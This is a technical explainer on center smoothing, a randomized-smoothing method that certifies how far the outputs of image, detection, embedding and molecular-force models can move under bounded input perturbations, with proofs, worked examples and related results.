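# Center smoothing: certified bounds on how far a model's output can move

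## What it means to certify an output that is not a class label

Center smoothing turns a machine-learning model into a new model whose output provably stays within a computed distance when the input changes by a bounded amount. Kumar and Goldstein (2021) introduced it in *Center Smoothing* for models that return images, boxes, sets and other structured objects. It belongs to the study of adversarial robustness, which deals with adversarial perturbations, small input changes that an attacker picks to make a model go wrong. Most proofs in that field concern classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. A classifier is safe if its label stays the same for every sufficiently small change of the input.

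That definition is no use for a model that returns an image. Changing one input pixel of an upscaling network, for example, almost always changes the output, usually harmlessly. The size of the change is what matters, and for many networks it is large.

### Small changes in, large changes out

Upscaling (super-resolution) networks produce a large, sharp photograph from a small one. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) let every pixel of the small photograph change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps and searched for the most damaging change. They compared images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels (dB) that rises as two images become more alike, and treated a pair above 30 dB as visually identical. For the EDSR network, on a set of five test photographs, the clean and altered inputs scored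 41.37 dB against each other, but their upscaled versions scored 17.05 dB. Bicubic interpolation, an older formula that involves no learning, gives poorer pictures from clean inputs but was much more stable.

Random noise does far less harm than a worst-case change of the same size. Dai and Jiang (2026, *RefSR-Adv*) measured both on four networks that upscale an image using a second, high-resolution reference image, and they altered only the reference. Random noise lowered output quality by 0.01 to 0.20 dB, while the worst-case change lowered it by 3.56 to 10.64 dB. So a model can pass any number of random-noise tests and still fail against an attacker who knows its internals.

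The stakes are higher in medicine, where software rebuilds an image from the frequencies a magnetic resonance (MRI) scanner records. The record is often incomplete because a full scan takes too long. In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) tested six networks for MRI and CT scans and reported that tiny perturbations caused serious artefacts in four of them. In one case, the smallest perturbation was invisible to the eye but produced a wrong image that a clinician would find hard to dismiss as unphysical.

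A classifier that answers "is there a cat in the image?" has to jump from yes to no somewhere, so some images will always lie next to the jump. Rebuilding an MRI scan involves no such jump. Stable and accurate methods for it exist, and their outputs vary continuously with the measurements. It is therefore reasonable to demand that a learned method's output move only a little when the measurements change slightly.

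Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make networks add a short white line to the middle of the rebuilt scan by perturbing their inputs. On brain scans with a network called UNet, the clean and perturbed inputs scored 61.72 dB against each other on average, where higher means more similar, and their reconstructions scored 26.00 dB. A second network, VarNet, did better on the same kind of scan, with reconstructions scoring 41.72 dB. That score is weak evidence of robustness, because the line covers a small part of the image and barely affects a score computed over the whole image. The researchers found that standard quality scores could not separate reliable reconstructions from those with invented details. They also note that the literature disagrees about how fragile these networks are, and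 that at least one earlier study found them resilient.

An image generator's input is a list of numbers, called the latent vector, which it turns into a picture. Kumar and Goldstein describe attacks that change this vector slightly so that the generator produces a different-looking picture.

An embedding is even less like a label. It is a list of numbers that a network computes from an image, and similar images should get nearby lists. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used embeddings from the widely used image-and-text model CLIP to decide which of two pictures is more like a third. One version of CLIP agreed with human judgements 81.7% of the time on clean images and 0.0% under small perturbations. Mansur, Yadav and Mishra (2026), in *Cracks in Embeddings*, report that the cosine similarity between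 clean and perturbed embeddings of chest X-rays (1 means the same direction) fell as low as 0.33. Some of their perturbations are large, such as more than doubling the brightness, so this number alone is weak evidence about invisible changes. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) defines robustness without labels, by the largest angle between the embeddings of any two perturbed versions of an image.

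### The form of the certificate

All these cases call for a bound on distance. Kumar and Goldstein's certificate has this form:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x - x'\|_2 \le \epsilon_1, \qquad d(\bar f(x), \bar f(x')) \le \epsilon_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the clean input, $x'$ is any altered version of it, $\bar f$ is the protected model and $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. The user chooses the input radius $\epsilon_1$, and the procedure computes the certified output radius $\epsilon_2$ separately for each input. Because the guarantee holds for every $x'$ within $\epsilon_1$ of $x$, it covers even attacks within that radius that nobody has invented yet. An ordinary robustness test shows only that a particular attack failed, and researchers have broken many defences tested that way by using stronger attacks.

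The size of a perturbation is its Euclidean norm, written $\|\cdot\|_2$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. A change of 0.3 in one pixel and 0.4 in another has size 0.5. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of size 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1000 pixels by 8 steps each.

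This is a different budget from the cap on each pixel that Choi and colleagues used. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, moving all 150,528 values by 8 steps gives a change with a Euclidean size of about 12, well beyond the radii in most certificates. Smoothing also doesn't convert easily from one budget to the other. Kumar's dissertation, *Extending the Scope of Provable Adversarial Robustness in Machine Learning*, proves that when the smoothing noise is independent and identically distributed across dimensions, certificates against a per-pixel cap shrink as the number of input dimensions grows, which makes them meaningless for images.

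A **metric** is a distance that is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical objects, and obeys the triangle inequality, $d(a,c) \le d(a,b) + d(b,c)$, which means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For the boxes that a face detector draws, one such metric is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the shared area to the total area the two boxes cover. If two 10-by-10-pixel boxes are offset sideways by one pixel, they share 90 pixels and together cover 110, so their distance is $1 - 90/110$, or about 0.18.

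Kumar and Goldstein's proofs use only symmetry and the triangle inequality, so their method also accepts a pseudometric, which may be zero between different objects. For instance, total variation distance compares two images by the differences between neighbouring pixels, and it is zero between a picture and a uniformly brighter copy. The triangle inequality is easy to violate. Croce and colleagues turn cosine similarity into a distance by taking the square root of 1 minus the similarity, and they note that the inequality fails without the root. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, 1 minus the similarity is about 0.29 for each adjacent pair but 1 for the outer pair, which is more than the other two values combined.

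The **ball** $\mathcal B(z,r)$ is the set of all objects within distance $r$ of $z$. Under the Jaccard distance, the ball of radius 0.2 around a face box contains every box that overlaps it by at least 80%. If the certified output radius is 0.2, no permitted perturbation can move the detector's box out of that ball.

The earlier guarantee for labels is a special case. If the distance between two labels is 0 when they agree and 1 when they differ, any $\epsilon_2$ below 1 means that the label cannot change. As with labels, the certificate bounds only how far the output can move, not how good the output is, so a useless model that returns the same grey square for every input has $\epsilon_2 = 0$.

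### Randomized smoothing for classifiers

One way to get a certificate is to analyse the network itself. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported that no exact method of this type had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations, which are far too small for realistic image tasks. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit by building a new function from the original network $f$, called the base model, without analysing $f$ itself.

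For a classifier the new function is a majority vote. Add Gaussian noise to the input, meaning an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each coordinate, and run the base model on the noisy copy. Repeat this many times. The smoothed model returns the label that comes up most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb P\left[f(x+\delta) = c\right], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

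A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one. The share of votes each class receives therefore cannot change much, even if the base model's outputs vary sharply from point to point.

The exact version of this statement is the one fact that center smoothing borrows. Take any event, that is, any yes/no question about the base model's output on a noisy copy. If the event has probability $p$ when the noise is centred on $x$, then at every input within Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ its probability is at least

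$$p_\epsilon = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ undoes $\Phi$.

For a shift of length $\epsilon$, the proof finds the region of input space that loses the most probability when the noise cloud shifts, among all regions that hold probability $p$ under the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues use an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, to show that this region is a half-space whose flat boundary is at right angles to the shift, with the cloud moving towards the boundary. Only position along the direction of the shift now matters, so the problem is one-dimensional. The boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the old centre and $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p) - \epsilon$ from the new one. Dividing the new distance by $\sigma$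 and applying $\Phi$ gives the formula.

Suppose an event has probability $p = 0.98$ and the perturbation is as large as the noise level, $\epsilon = \sigma$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.98)$ is about 2.05, and $\Phi(2.05 - 1)$ is about 0.85, so the event has probability at least 0.85 at the perturbed input for any network. An event that starts at 0.84 is only guaranteed a probability of about one half after the same shift, so a majority is no longer certain. Setting the bound to one half and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the certificate for a two-class vote, which is that a label winning with probability $p$ still wins under any perturbation smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

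The size of the perturbation matters only relative to the noise, and the formula does not involve the network's architecture or the number of pixels. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound cannot be improved without knowing more about the base model, since the half-space is a possible classifier. More noise gives a larger radius, but the base model then has to classify noisier images. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, their smoothed models were provably correct on 49% of test images against perturbations of size 0.5 and on 12% at size 3.0. Accuracy on clean images fell from 67% to 44% between those two settings.

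Smoothing uses the base model's tolerance of noise to construct a new model, and the bound applies to the new model, not to the base model. This is consistent with Dai and Jiang's comparison of random and worst-case changes, in which good behaviour under noise did not protect networks from worst-case changes.

### Why neither a vote nor an average is enough

Voting only works if some of the outputs are identical. If a reconstruction network processes a thousand noisy copies of a scan, it produces a thousand images that all differ in some pixel, so each image gets one vote. In image segmentation, every pixel has a label, so one could vote on each pixel separately, and researchers have built certificates that way. Kumar and Goldstein object that the uncertainty of the individual certificates accumulates, so some pixels in large images often remain ambiguous.

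Numeric outputs can be averaged instead of put to a vote, but a single extreme output can move an average arbitrarily far. If 999 outputs equal 0 and one equals 1000, the average is 1. A guarantee for averages therefore needs a limit on how extreme the outputs can be. The average can also be far from any sensible output. Suppose a photograph shows two faces, and the detector boxes the left one on half of the noisy copies and the right one on the other half. The average box sits in the gap between them. For sets or sentences, it is not clear what an average would be.

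Center smoothing returns the center of a small ball that contains at least half of the outputs. The Gaussian bound applies because each output is either inside the ball or outside it, even when no two outputs are identical.

### What kind of guarantee this is

No one can compute the probabilities in these formulas exactly for a neural network, so in practice one estimates them from samples, and the estimates can be off by chance. Cohen and colleagues handle this with confidence bounds, and their prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close. Certifying a radius of $4\sigma$ with 99.9% confidence takes around 100,000 noisy copies of the input, even if the base model gives the same label every time.

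Kumar and Goldstein set their procedure so that a certificate holds with probability at least 0.99. The remaining chance of failure, at most 1%, comes from the random draws of noise and does not depend on how likely or clever an attack is. If a bound is correct, an attacker cannot break it by trying more perturbations.

The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model. Computing it leaves the base model as fragile as before. If a hospital certified a smoothed reconstruction network but ran the original network once per scan to save time, it would have no guarantee for those reconstructions.

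## The proof that the center cannot move far

Kumar and Goldstein first prove their guarantee for an ideal smoothed model, built from the exact probabilities of the base model's noisy outputs. The sample-based version uses the same argument, with a margin for estimation error.

Let $X = x + \delta$ be a noisy copy of the input, so that $f(X)$ is a random output. The ideal smoothed model is

$$\bar f(x) = \arg\min_{z} \; r \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb P\left[f(X) \in \mathcal B(z, r)\right] \ge \tfrac12 .$$

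The smallest ball around each candidate $z$ that holds at least half of the probability determines the smoothed output, which is the candidate whose ball has the smallest radius. That ball is the **minimum enclosing ball**, and $r^*(x)$ is its radius. If several balls tie, any of their centers can be the output.

Suppose the base model returns the numbers 0, 1, 3, 6 and 50, each on one fifth of the noisy copies. A ball that holds at least half of the probability must contain at least three of these values. The smallest such ball contains 0, 1 and 3. Its center and radius are both 1.5, so the smoothed output is 1.5, a value the base model never returns.

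### A second ball around the same center

A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so the guarantee needs a larger ball with some probability to spare. Let $R$ be a radius that satisfies

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x-x'\|_2 \le \epsilon_1, \qquad \mathbb P\left[f(X') \in \mathcal B(\bar f(x), R)\right] > \tfrac12 ,$$

where $X'$ is a noisy copy of $x'$. The ball stays centered on the clean output, and it must hold more than half of the outputs wherever the attacker moves the input.

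The Gaussian bound gives such a radius from the clean input alone. If the ball holds a share $p$ of the outputs at $x$, it holds at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - h)$ of the outputs at $x'$, where $h = \epsilon_1/\sigma$ is the ratio of the input radius to the noise level. This lower bound exceeds one half when $p > \Phi(h)$, so the ball must hold more than 84.1% of the clean outputs at $h = 1$, 93.3% at $h = 1.5$ and 97.7% at $h = 2$.

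### The proof

Theorem 1 states that $d(\bar f(x), \bar f(x')) \le 2R$ for every $x'$ within $\epsilon_1$ of $x$. To prove it, we fix one such $x'$ and consider only the outputs at $x'$.

1. The ball of radius $R$ around the clean center $\bar f(x)$ holds more than half of these outputs, by the choice of $R$.
2. The ball of radius $r^*(x')$ around the new center $\bar f(x')$ holds at least half of them, by the definition of the smoothed model.
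3. The two shares add up to more than 1, which is impossible for balls with nothing in common. So some object $y$ lies in both.
4. This $y$ is within $R$ of the old center and within $r^*(x')$ of the new one. By the triangle inequality, the two centers are at most $R + r^*(x')$ apart.
5. The first ball already holds more than half of the outputs at $x'$, so the smallest ball that holds half of them cannot have a larger radius. Hence $r^*(x') \le R$, and the centers are at most $2R$ apart.

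The last step of the published proof refers to the outputs at $x$ but should refer to those at $x'$. The slip is harmless, because the condition on $R$ covers $x'$. The inequality in that condition must be strict, because if both balls held exactly half of the outputs, they could lie far apart with no point in common.

For the sampled version, Kumar and Goldstein require slightly more than half in the first ball and allow slightly less than half in the second. The shares still add up to more than 1, so the rest of the proof holds.

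### Whether the factor of two can go

The condition on $R$ alone cannot give a bound below $2R$. Suppose the outputs are numbers, the clean center is 0, and the perturbation puts 45% of the outputs at $-R$, 10% at $R$ and 45% just below $3R$. The interval from $-R$ to $R$ contains 55% of them, so the condition holds. But the interval from $R$ to just below $3R$ also contains 55% and is slightly shorter, so the new center is its midpoint, just below $2R$.

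Gaussian noise does not rule this behaviour out. Take an input that is a single number, with noise level 1, a clean input of 0 and a perturbed input of 2, so that $h = 2$. Let the base model return one of four values, depending on where the noisy input falls:

| Noisy input | Output | Share at clean input 0 | Share at perturbed input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.36 | $0$ | 64% | 5% |
| 0.36 to 1.87 | $-R$ | 33% | 40% |
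| 1.87 to 2.13 | $R$ | 1% | 10% |
| above 2.13 | just below $3R$ | 2% | 45% |

The clean center is 0 because more than half of the clean outputs equal 0. The ball of radius $R$ around 0 holds about 98.3% of the clean outputs, above the 97.7% threshold, and any smaller ball around 0 holds only 64%. The certificate is therefore exactly $2R$. At the perturbed input, the smallest ball with half of the outputs covers the last two values, so the center moves by almost $2R$.

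For many other base models $2R$ is too pessimistic. In the photograph with two faces, the detector might box the left face on 60% of the noisy copies and the right face on 40%, always with the same two boxes. The boxes do not overlap, so their Jaccard distance is 1. At $h = 1$ the ball around the left box has to include the right box, which makes $R = 1$ and the certified bound 2. A Jaccard distance can never exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. The smoothed detector could still switch faces, however, because the Gaussian bound allows the left box's share to fall from 60% to 23%. Center smoothing does not remove such jumps, which appear in the certificate as a large radius.

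Step 5 is also looser than it needs to be. Any ball that holds more than $\Phi(h)$ of the clean outputs still holds more than half after the perturbation, whatever its center. So $r^*(x')$ is at most the radius of the smallest such ball, which can be well below $R$. With the outputs 0, 1, 3, 6 and 50 and $h = 1$, the ball has to hold all five values. A ball centered at 1.5 needs a radius of 48.5 to do this, but one centered at 25 needs a radius of only 25. Using the smaller radius to bound $r^*(x')$ lowers the overall bound from 97 to $48.5 + 25 = 73.5$.

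### What the proof asks of the distance

The distance enters the proof in step 4, which uses the triangle inequality and symmetry. Symmetry is needed because the second ball limits the distance from $\bar f(x')$ to $y$, while the inequality adds the distance from $y$ to $\bar f(x')$. No step requires two objects at distance zero to be identical, so a pseudometric is enough.

Angular distance is a pseudometric that Kumar and Goldstein use in some of their experiments. It is the angle between two vectors divided by 180 degrees, so two vectors that point the same way are at distance zero whatever their lengths. A small certified angular distance therefore does not limit how much a vector's length can change.

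Some distances depend on the direction of comparison. For example, the distance from one shape to another can be defined as how far the first shape's most distant point lies from the second shape. If the first shape is a single dot and the second is the same dot plus another 10 pixels away, the distance is 0 from the first to the second and 10 from the second to the first. Kumar and Goldstein suggest replacing such a distance with the sum or the maximum of the two directions. Both are symmetric, and both obey the triangle inequality if the original distance does. A bound on either one also bounds the distance in each direction.

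Squared distances break the triangle inequality itself. Going from 0 to 2 on a line costs 4 in squared distance, but going by way of 1 costs only $1 + 1 = 2$. They still obey a relaxed triangle inequality,

$$d(a,c) \le \gamma\left(d(a,b) + d(b,c)\right),$$

with $\gamma = 2$, because $(s+t)^2 \le 2s^2 + 2t^2$ for any two numbers. Cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) belongs here too, since it equals half the squared Euclidean distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1.

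The same holds for LPIPS, a learned image distance. It runs two images through a neural network and takes a weighted sum of the squared differences between the network's internal features. An image distance that compares features in this way has the same $\gamma$ as the feature distance.

Only step 4 of the proof changes. The bound becomes $\gamma(R + r^*(x'))$, which is at most $2\gamma R$, or $4R$ for squared distances. The ordinary theorem gives the same $4R$, because the square root of a squared distance obeys the normal triangle inequality, so the center moves by at most $2\sqrt R$ in that distance, or $4R$ after squaring. In practice the factors are larger, 3 for ordinary distances and 10 for LPIPS, because the center is computed from samples.

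### Outliers move the average but not the center

If the value 50 in the five-number example becomes 5000, the average rises from 12 to 1002 and the center stays at 1.5. The center also stays put in a more general case. Suppose the smallest ball has radius $r$ and holds more than half of the outputs, and some of the outputs outside it move to places more than $3r$ from its center. Any other ball with half of the outputs must include at least one output from the original ball. If it also includes a moved output, it contains two points more than $2r$ apart, so its radius is larger than $r$. If it includes no moved output, it already held half of the outputs before the move, so its radius is at least $r$.

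Statisticians measure this kind of resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted observations that can push an estimate to infinity. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives a breakdown point of $1/(N+1)$, the worst possible, for the average of $N$ observations, and 1/2 for the median. The center of a majority ball requires only a distance, not the sortable numbers that the median needs.

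Both the center and the overlap argument have a history in statistics. *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* (2013) traces the general idea to a 1983 book by Nemirovsky and Yudin and analyses a version in which the center must be one of the observed points. In *GROS*, Cholaquidis, Joly and Moreno (2024) combine several independent estimates of an unknown quantity by taking the center of the smallest ball that holds more than half of them. They prove that if more than half of the estimates lie within $t$ of some object, the center lies within $2t$ of that object. This result becomes Theorem 1 when the object is the clean center, $t$ is $R$, and the estimates are the outputs at $x'$. Kumar and Goldstein add the link to randomized smoothing, in which the Gaussian bound guarantees the majority for every perturbed input at once.

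Cholaquidis and colleagues also study centers that must come from a set of allowed objects. This restriction increases their bound by the distance from the target object to the set. In center smoothing the target is the clean center, which already belongs to the set, so that distance is zero. One could therefore restrict the smoothed output to, say, boxes with whole-number coordinates and keep the factor of two. This works only if the set is the same for every input. If the center must be one of the sampled outputs, the set changes with the input and the factor rises to three.

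Nearly half of the outputs can be outliers without moving the center far, but the certificate $R$ stays small only if at most 15.9% of the clean outputs are outliers at $h = 1$, or 2.3% at $h = 2$. In the five-number example, one fifth of the outputs are outliers. Changing 50 to 5000 leaves the smoothed output at 1.5 but raises $R$ from 48.5 to 4998.5. Center smoothing needs no limit on the size of the outputs, but its certificate can be very large.

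### Noise that is not Gaussian

The proof uses the Gaussian bound only once, to turn a ball's share of the clean outputs into a guaranteed share after the perturbation. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, explain that using any other noise requires, for each radius $a$, a lower bound on the probability that an output at the perturbed input lies within $a$ of the clean center. Whether an output lies within $a$ of the center is a yes/no question, so existing bounds for two-class classifiers apply directly.

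Different noise protects against different perturbations. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise, gives a bound that depends on the sum of the absolute changes to the input. For binary inputs, flipping each bit at random gives a bound that depends on how many bits the attacker changes.

Suppose a ball holds a share $p$ of the clean outputs. We can find the worst case by ranking the noisy inputs according to how much less likely the perturbation makes them, then adding them from the top until their clean probability reaches $p$. This gives the half-space for Gaussian noise, and the method also works for other noise. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) treats this as a knapsack problem and extends it, for two-class classifiers, to inputs that mix continuous and discrete parts.

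Differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a published result can reveal about one person's data, gives another bound of this kind. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a version for inputs with a distance between them, in which a small change to the input cannot change the probability of any output event by much. Suppose the noise ensures that no event becomes more than 2.72 times as likely when the input moves within the permitted radius. If a ball contains more than 81.6% of the clean outputs, less than 18.4% lie outside it. Less than half can then lie outside after the perturbation, so Theorem 1 applies.

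Schuchardt and colleagues also point to patch attacks, in which the attacker controls every pixel in one block of the image, for example by placing a sticker in front of the camera. The change inside the block can be far too large for a Euclidean budget. Derandomized smoothing, an existing defence for classifiers, handles this by running the base model on small pieces of the image. Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide and the base model runs once on each of the 32 bands of 4 adjacent columns, including those that wrap around the edge. A sticker 5 pixels wide touches only 8 of these bands, so it can change at most a quarter of the outputs. A ball that holds more than 75% of the outputs for the clean image therefore still holds more than half of the outputs after the attack.

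Schuchardt and colleagues give the example of combining such bounds with center smoothing to protect image-reconstruction models against patches, but they report no experiment. This would probably be hard to do well, because a network that rebuilds a whole picture from a narrow band has to infer most of it, and its outputs would spread out and enlarge $R$.

### Graphs, point clouds and molecules

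Schuchardt and colleagues mainly study data with symmetries. If a molecule rotates, the forces on its atoms should rotate with it, so a robust prediction of those forces should also rotate rather than stay constant. The input distance also needs care, because renumbering a graph's nodes can change a large part of the table that records its edges, even though the graph is the same.

The researchers define robustness against an attacker who can make a small perturbation and then apply any symmetry, such as a rotation. They undo the symmetry on the output before measuring how far the prediction moved. A model is *equivariant* if transforming its input always transforms its output in the corresponding way. They prove that, for an equivariant model, an ordinary certificate against small perturbations also covers all transformed versions of the perturbed inputs.

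Smoothing an equivariant base model could destroy its equivariance, but not if both the noise and the rule for summarizing the outputs respect the symmetry. Gaussian noise with the same spread in every direction respects rotations, reflections and shifts. The center respects every transformation that preserves the output distance, because such a transformation moves each ball without changing its radius or the share of outputs it contains. The average also respects rotations, but taking the median of each coordinate separately generally doesn't, because the result depends on where the axes point.

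Of the three tasks tested, only predicting molecular forces used center smoothing. For point clouds (sets of points in space that represent objects) and for the nodes of graphs, the models predict labels, so a majority vote was enough. In the graph experiment, the noise deleted each edge with probability 0.8 and added each missing edge with probability 0.001. The resulting certificates limit the effect of inserting and deleting edges, however the attacker numbers the nodes. They therefore support the use of non-Gaussian noise and the treatment of symmetry, but not center smoothing.

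For the forces, the researchers smoothed the network DimeNet++ on eight collections of molecular configurations, with a noise level of 1 femtometre (fm). They measured the output distance as the average length of the change in the force on each atom. For perturbations of up to 2 fm, the average certified bounds were 2 to 13 times smaller than the network's average test errors, which ranged from 0.19 to 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. The smoothed model never abstained, even though the base model had not trained on noisy inputs.

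These bounds are tight, but they cover only tiny perturbations. Two femtometres is one fifty-thousandth of an ångström (Å), and a chemical bond is roughly 1 Å long. Schuchardt and colleagues are concerned more with measurement errors and errors from earlier simulation steps than with attackers. They found that the certified distance grows roughly in proportion to the noise level. If it grows exactly in proportion, certifying perturbations of 200 fm, still only 0.002 Å, would give bounds about 8 to 50 times larger than the test errors.

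The certified distances also depended heavily on the base model. SphereNet predicted forces more accurately than SchNet, with test errors of 0.45 to 1.4 kcal/mol/Å compared with 0.51 to 1.89. But for perturbations of up to 2 fm, its average certified distances were much larger, at 0.35 to 1.61 kcal/mol/Å compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for SchNet.

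## Computing the center and the certificate from samples

Kumar and Goldstein use samples to approximate the ideal smoothed model of Theorem 1. Their Smooth procedure computes the output for one input, and Certify bounds how far that output can move.

### Smooth

1. Run the base model on $n$ noisy copies of the input.
2. For each of the $n$ outputs, compute the distances to all $n$ outputs, including itself, and take their median. This median is the radius of the smallest ball around that output that holds half of the sample. The output with the smallest median becomes the center.
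3. Run the base model on $n$ new noisy copies and count the share of outputs that land in the center's ball.
4. Return the center, or abstain (return nothing) if that share is too far below one half.

In the earlier example with the outputs 0, 1, 3, 6 and 50, the median distances are 3, 2, 3, 5 and 47. Smooth picks 1, which has the smallest median distance, and gets a ball of radius 2. It can't pick the ideal center, 1.5, because that point is not in the sample.

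Step 3 uses a new batch because Smooth fitted the ball to the first batch, so the fraction of the first batch inside the ball tends to overstate the probability that a new sample lands there.

The rule in step 4 uses two margins. The user sets the first, $\Delta$, which is 0.05 in most of Kumar and Goldstein's experiments. The ball around the clean center must hold more than $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ of the outputs after any permitted perturbation, while the ball around the new center may hold as little as $\tfrac12 - \Delta$. The second margin allows for sampling error:

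$$\Delta_1 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha_1)}{2n}} .$$

The margin $\Delta_1$ comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a share in a sample differs from the true probability by more than a given amount. $\alpha_1$ is the failure probability the user accepts for this step. With $\alpha_1 = 0.005$ and $n = 10{,}000$, $\Delta_1$ is about 0.017. Smooth subtracts $\Delta_1$ from the share in the new batch and abstains if the result is below $\tfrac12 - \Delta$, so at least 46.7% of the new outputs must land in the ball. It also abstains if $\Delta_1$ exceeds $\Delta$, so a batch needs at least about 1,200 copies at these settings.

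Shares in a batch of 10,000 typically vary by about half a percentage point, so a shortfall of more than three points is rare. A smoothed classifier abstains when the vote is close, but Smooth does not abstain just because the outputs disagree. Some ball always holds half of them, and the ball is large if they are widely scattered. So although the molecular-force model of Schuchardt and colleagues never abstained, that is not evidence that its outputs were stable.

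### Why the factor rises from two to three

Suppose the smallest ball that holds half of the sampled outputs has radius $r$. Its center can be any object in the output space. Any two outputs in this ball are at most $2r$ apart, because each is within $r$ of the center, so a ball of radius $2r$ around any one of them also holds half of the sample. Smooth picks the sampled output that needs the smallest radius to cover half of the sample, so that radius is at most $2r$. In Kumar and Goldstein's notation, the approximation factor $\beta$ is 2.

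To derive the certificate, let $\hat R$ be the radius of a ball around the clean center that holds more than $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ of the outputs at every permitted $x'$. For a particular $x'$, let $\hat r$ be the radius of the smallest ball, with any center, that holds at least $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ of the outputs.

With high probability, the ball of radius $\hat r$ contains at least half of the outputs that Smooth samples at $x'$. The smallest ball with half of the sample is then no larger than $\hat r$, and Smooth's ball is no larger than $2\hat r$. If Smooth does not abstain, its ball also holds at least $\tfrac12 - \Delta$ of all outputs at $x'$, again with high probability. It must therefore overlap the ball of radius $\hat R$ around the clean center, which puts the two centers at most $\hat R + 2\hat r$ apart. Since the ball of radius $\hat R$ is itself one of the balls that hold $\tfrac12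 + \Delta$, $\hat r$ cannot exceed $\hat R$. The certified output radius is therefore

$$\epsilon_2 = (1+\beta)\hat R = 3\hat R .$$

For Jaccard and angular distance, which never exceed 1, this bound is uninformative once $\hat R$ reaches one third.

The factor of three cannot be lowered without changing the rule. Hsu and Sabato show this in *Loss minimization and parameter estimation with heavy tails* with points on a line. In a version adapted to $\Delta = 0.05$, the clean center is 0, and the perturbation puts 44% of the outputs at $-\hat R$, 12% at $\hat R$ and 44% at $3\hat R$. The ball of radius $\hat R$ around 0 holds 56% of the outputs, as required. The median distance to the outputs is $2\hat R$ from each of the three values, so the rule may return $3\hat R$, which is $3\hat R$ away from the clean center.

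A cleverer rule for choosing among the samples would not help in general. Hsu and Sabato prove this with an artificial distance. Suppose the outputs at $x'$ are split equally among three objects, $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$, and the clean center could be $a_1$, $a_2$ or $a_3$. Each $a_i$ is at distance 3 from $b_i$ and at distance 1 from the other two objects, so two thirds of the outputs are within 1 of every candidate, and the sample cannot be used to tell which candidate is right. If the rule returns $b_1$, the clean center could be $a_1$, at distance 3, and the same goes for $b_2$ and $b_3$. Doing better requires either knowing more about the distance or considering centers outside the sample.

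Another rule returns the sample with the smallest total distance to the others. Hsu and Sabato show that its factor is $2 + 1/(2\Delta)$ when the ball around the clean center holds a share of $\tfrac12 + \Delta$. At $\Delta = 0.05$, the factor is 12. Distant outliers increase a sum of distances but have little effect on a median.

### Finding a smaller ball

Shenmaier (2013) proved in *The smallest k-enclosing ball problem* that finding the smallest ball containing at least $k$ of a set of points in Euclidean space is strongly NP-hard when the number of dimensions can grow. No efficient algorithm can therefore solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *A branch-and-bound algorithm for the minimum radius k-enclosing ball problem* (2017) explains that the proof converts a standard hard problem, finding $k$ mutually connected nodes in a network, into a search for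 such a ball. The smallest ball can be found in polynomial time when the number of dimensions is fixed, but an image output has thousands of dimensions.

Shenmaier also gives an approximation whose running time grows as $n^{1/\varepsilon^2 + 1}$ for a relative error of $\varepsilon$ in the radius. Allowing an error of 100%, which is a factor of two, gives a running time proportional to $n^2$, like the selection step in Smooth. Reducing the error to 10% makes the running time proportional to $n^{101}$, which is impractical. Kumar and Goldstein point to another approximation for Euclidean outputs, based on core-sets, which are small subsets of the points that nearly determine the ball. Cavaleiro and Alizadeh (2022), in *A branch-and-bound method for the minimum k−enclosing ball problem*, report solving the problem exactly in a short time for small and medium-sized datasets.

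A ball with a radius within 10% of the smallest possible would lower the certificate from $3\hat R$ to $2.1\hat R$, if $\hat R$ stayed the same. But its center might be an object the base model never returns, such as a blend of several images. Smooth always returns an output of the base model, which matters if a blurred picture or a box between two faces would be useless. When there are only a few possible outputs, trying each one as the center finds the best ball exactly.

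### Earlier uses of the same rule

Kumar and Goldstein's way of choosing a center closely resembles an earlier method from *Smooth sensitivity and sampling in private data analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2007) for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person. The method computes the statistic on many random subsets of the data and returns the result that needs the smallest ball around it to hold slightly more than half of all the results. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith call this result the "center of attention". The surplus above one half allows for the few results that change when one person's record changes.

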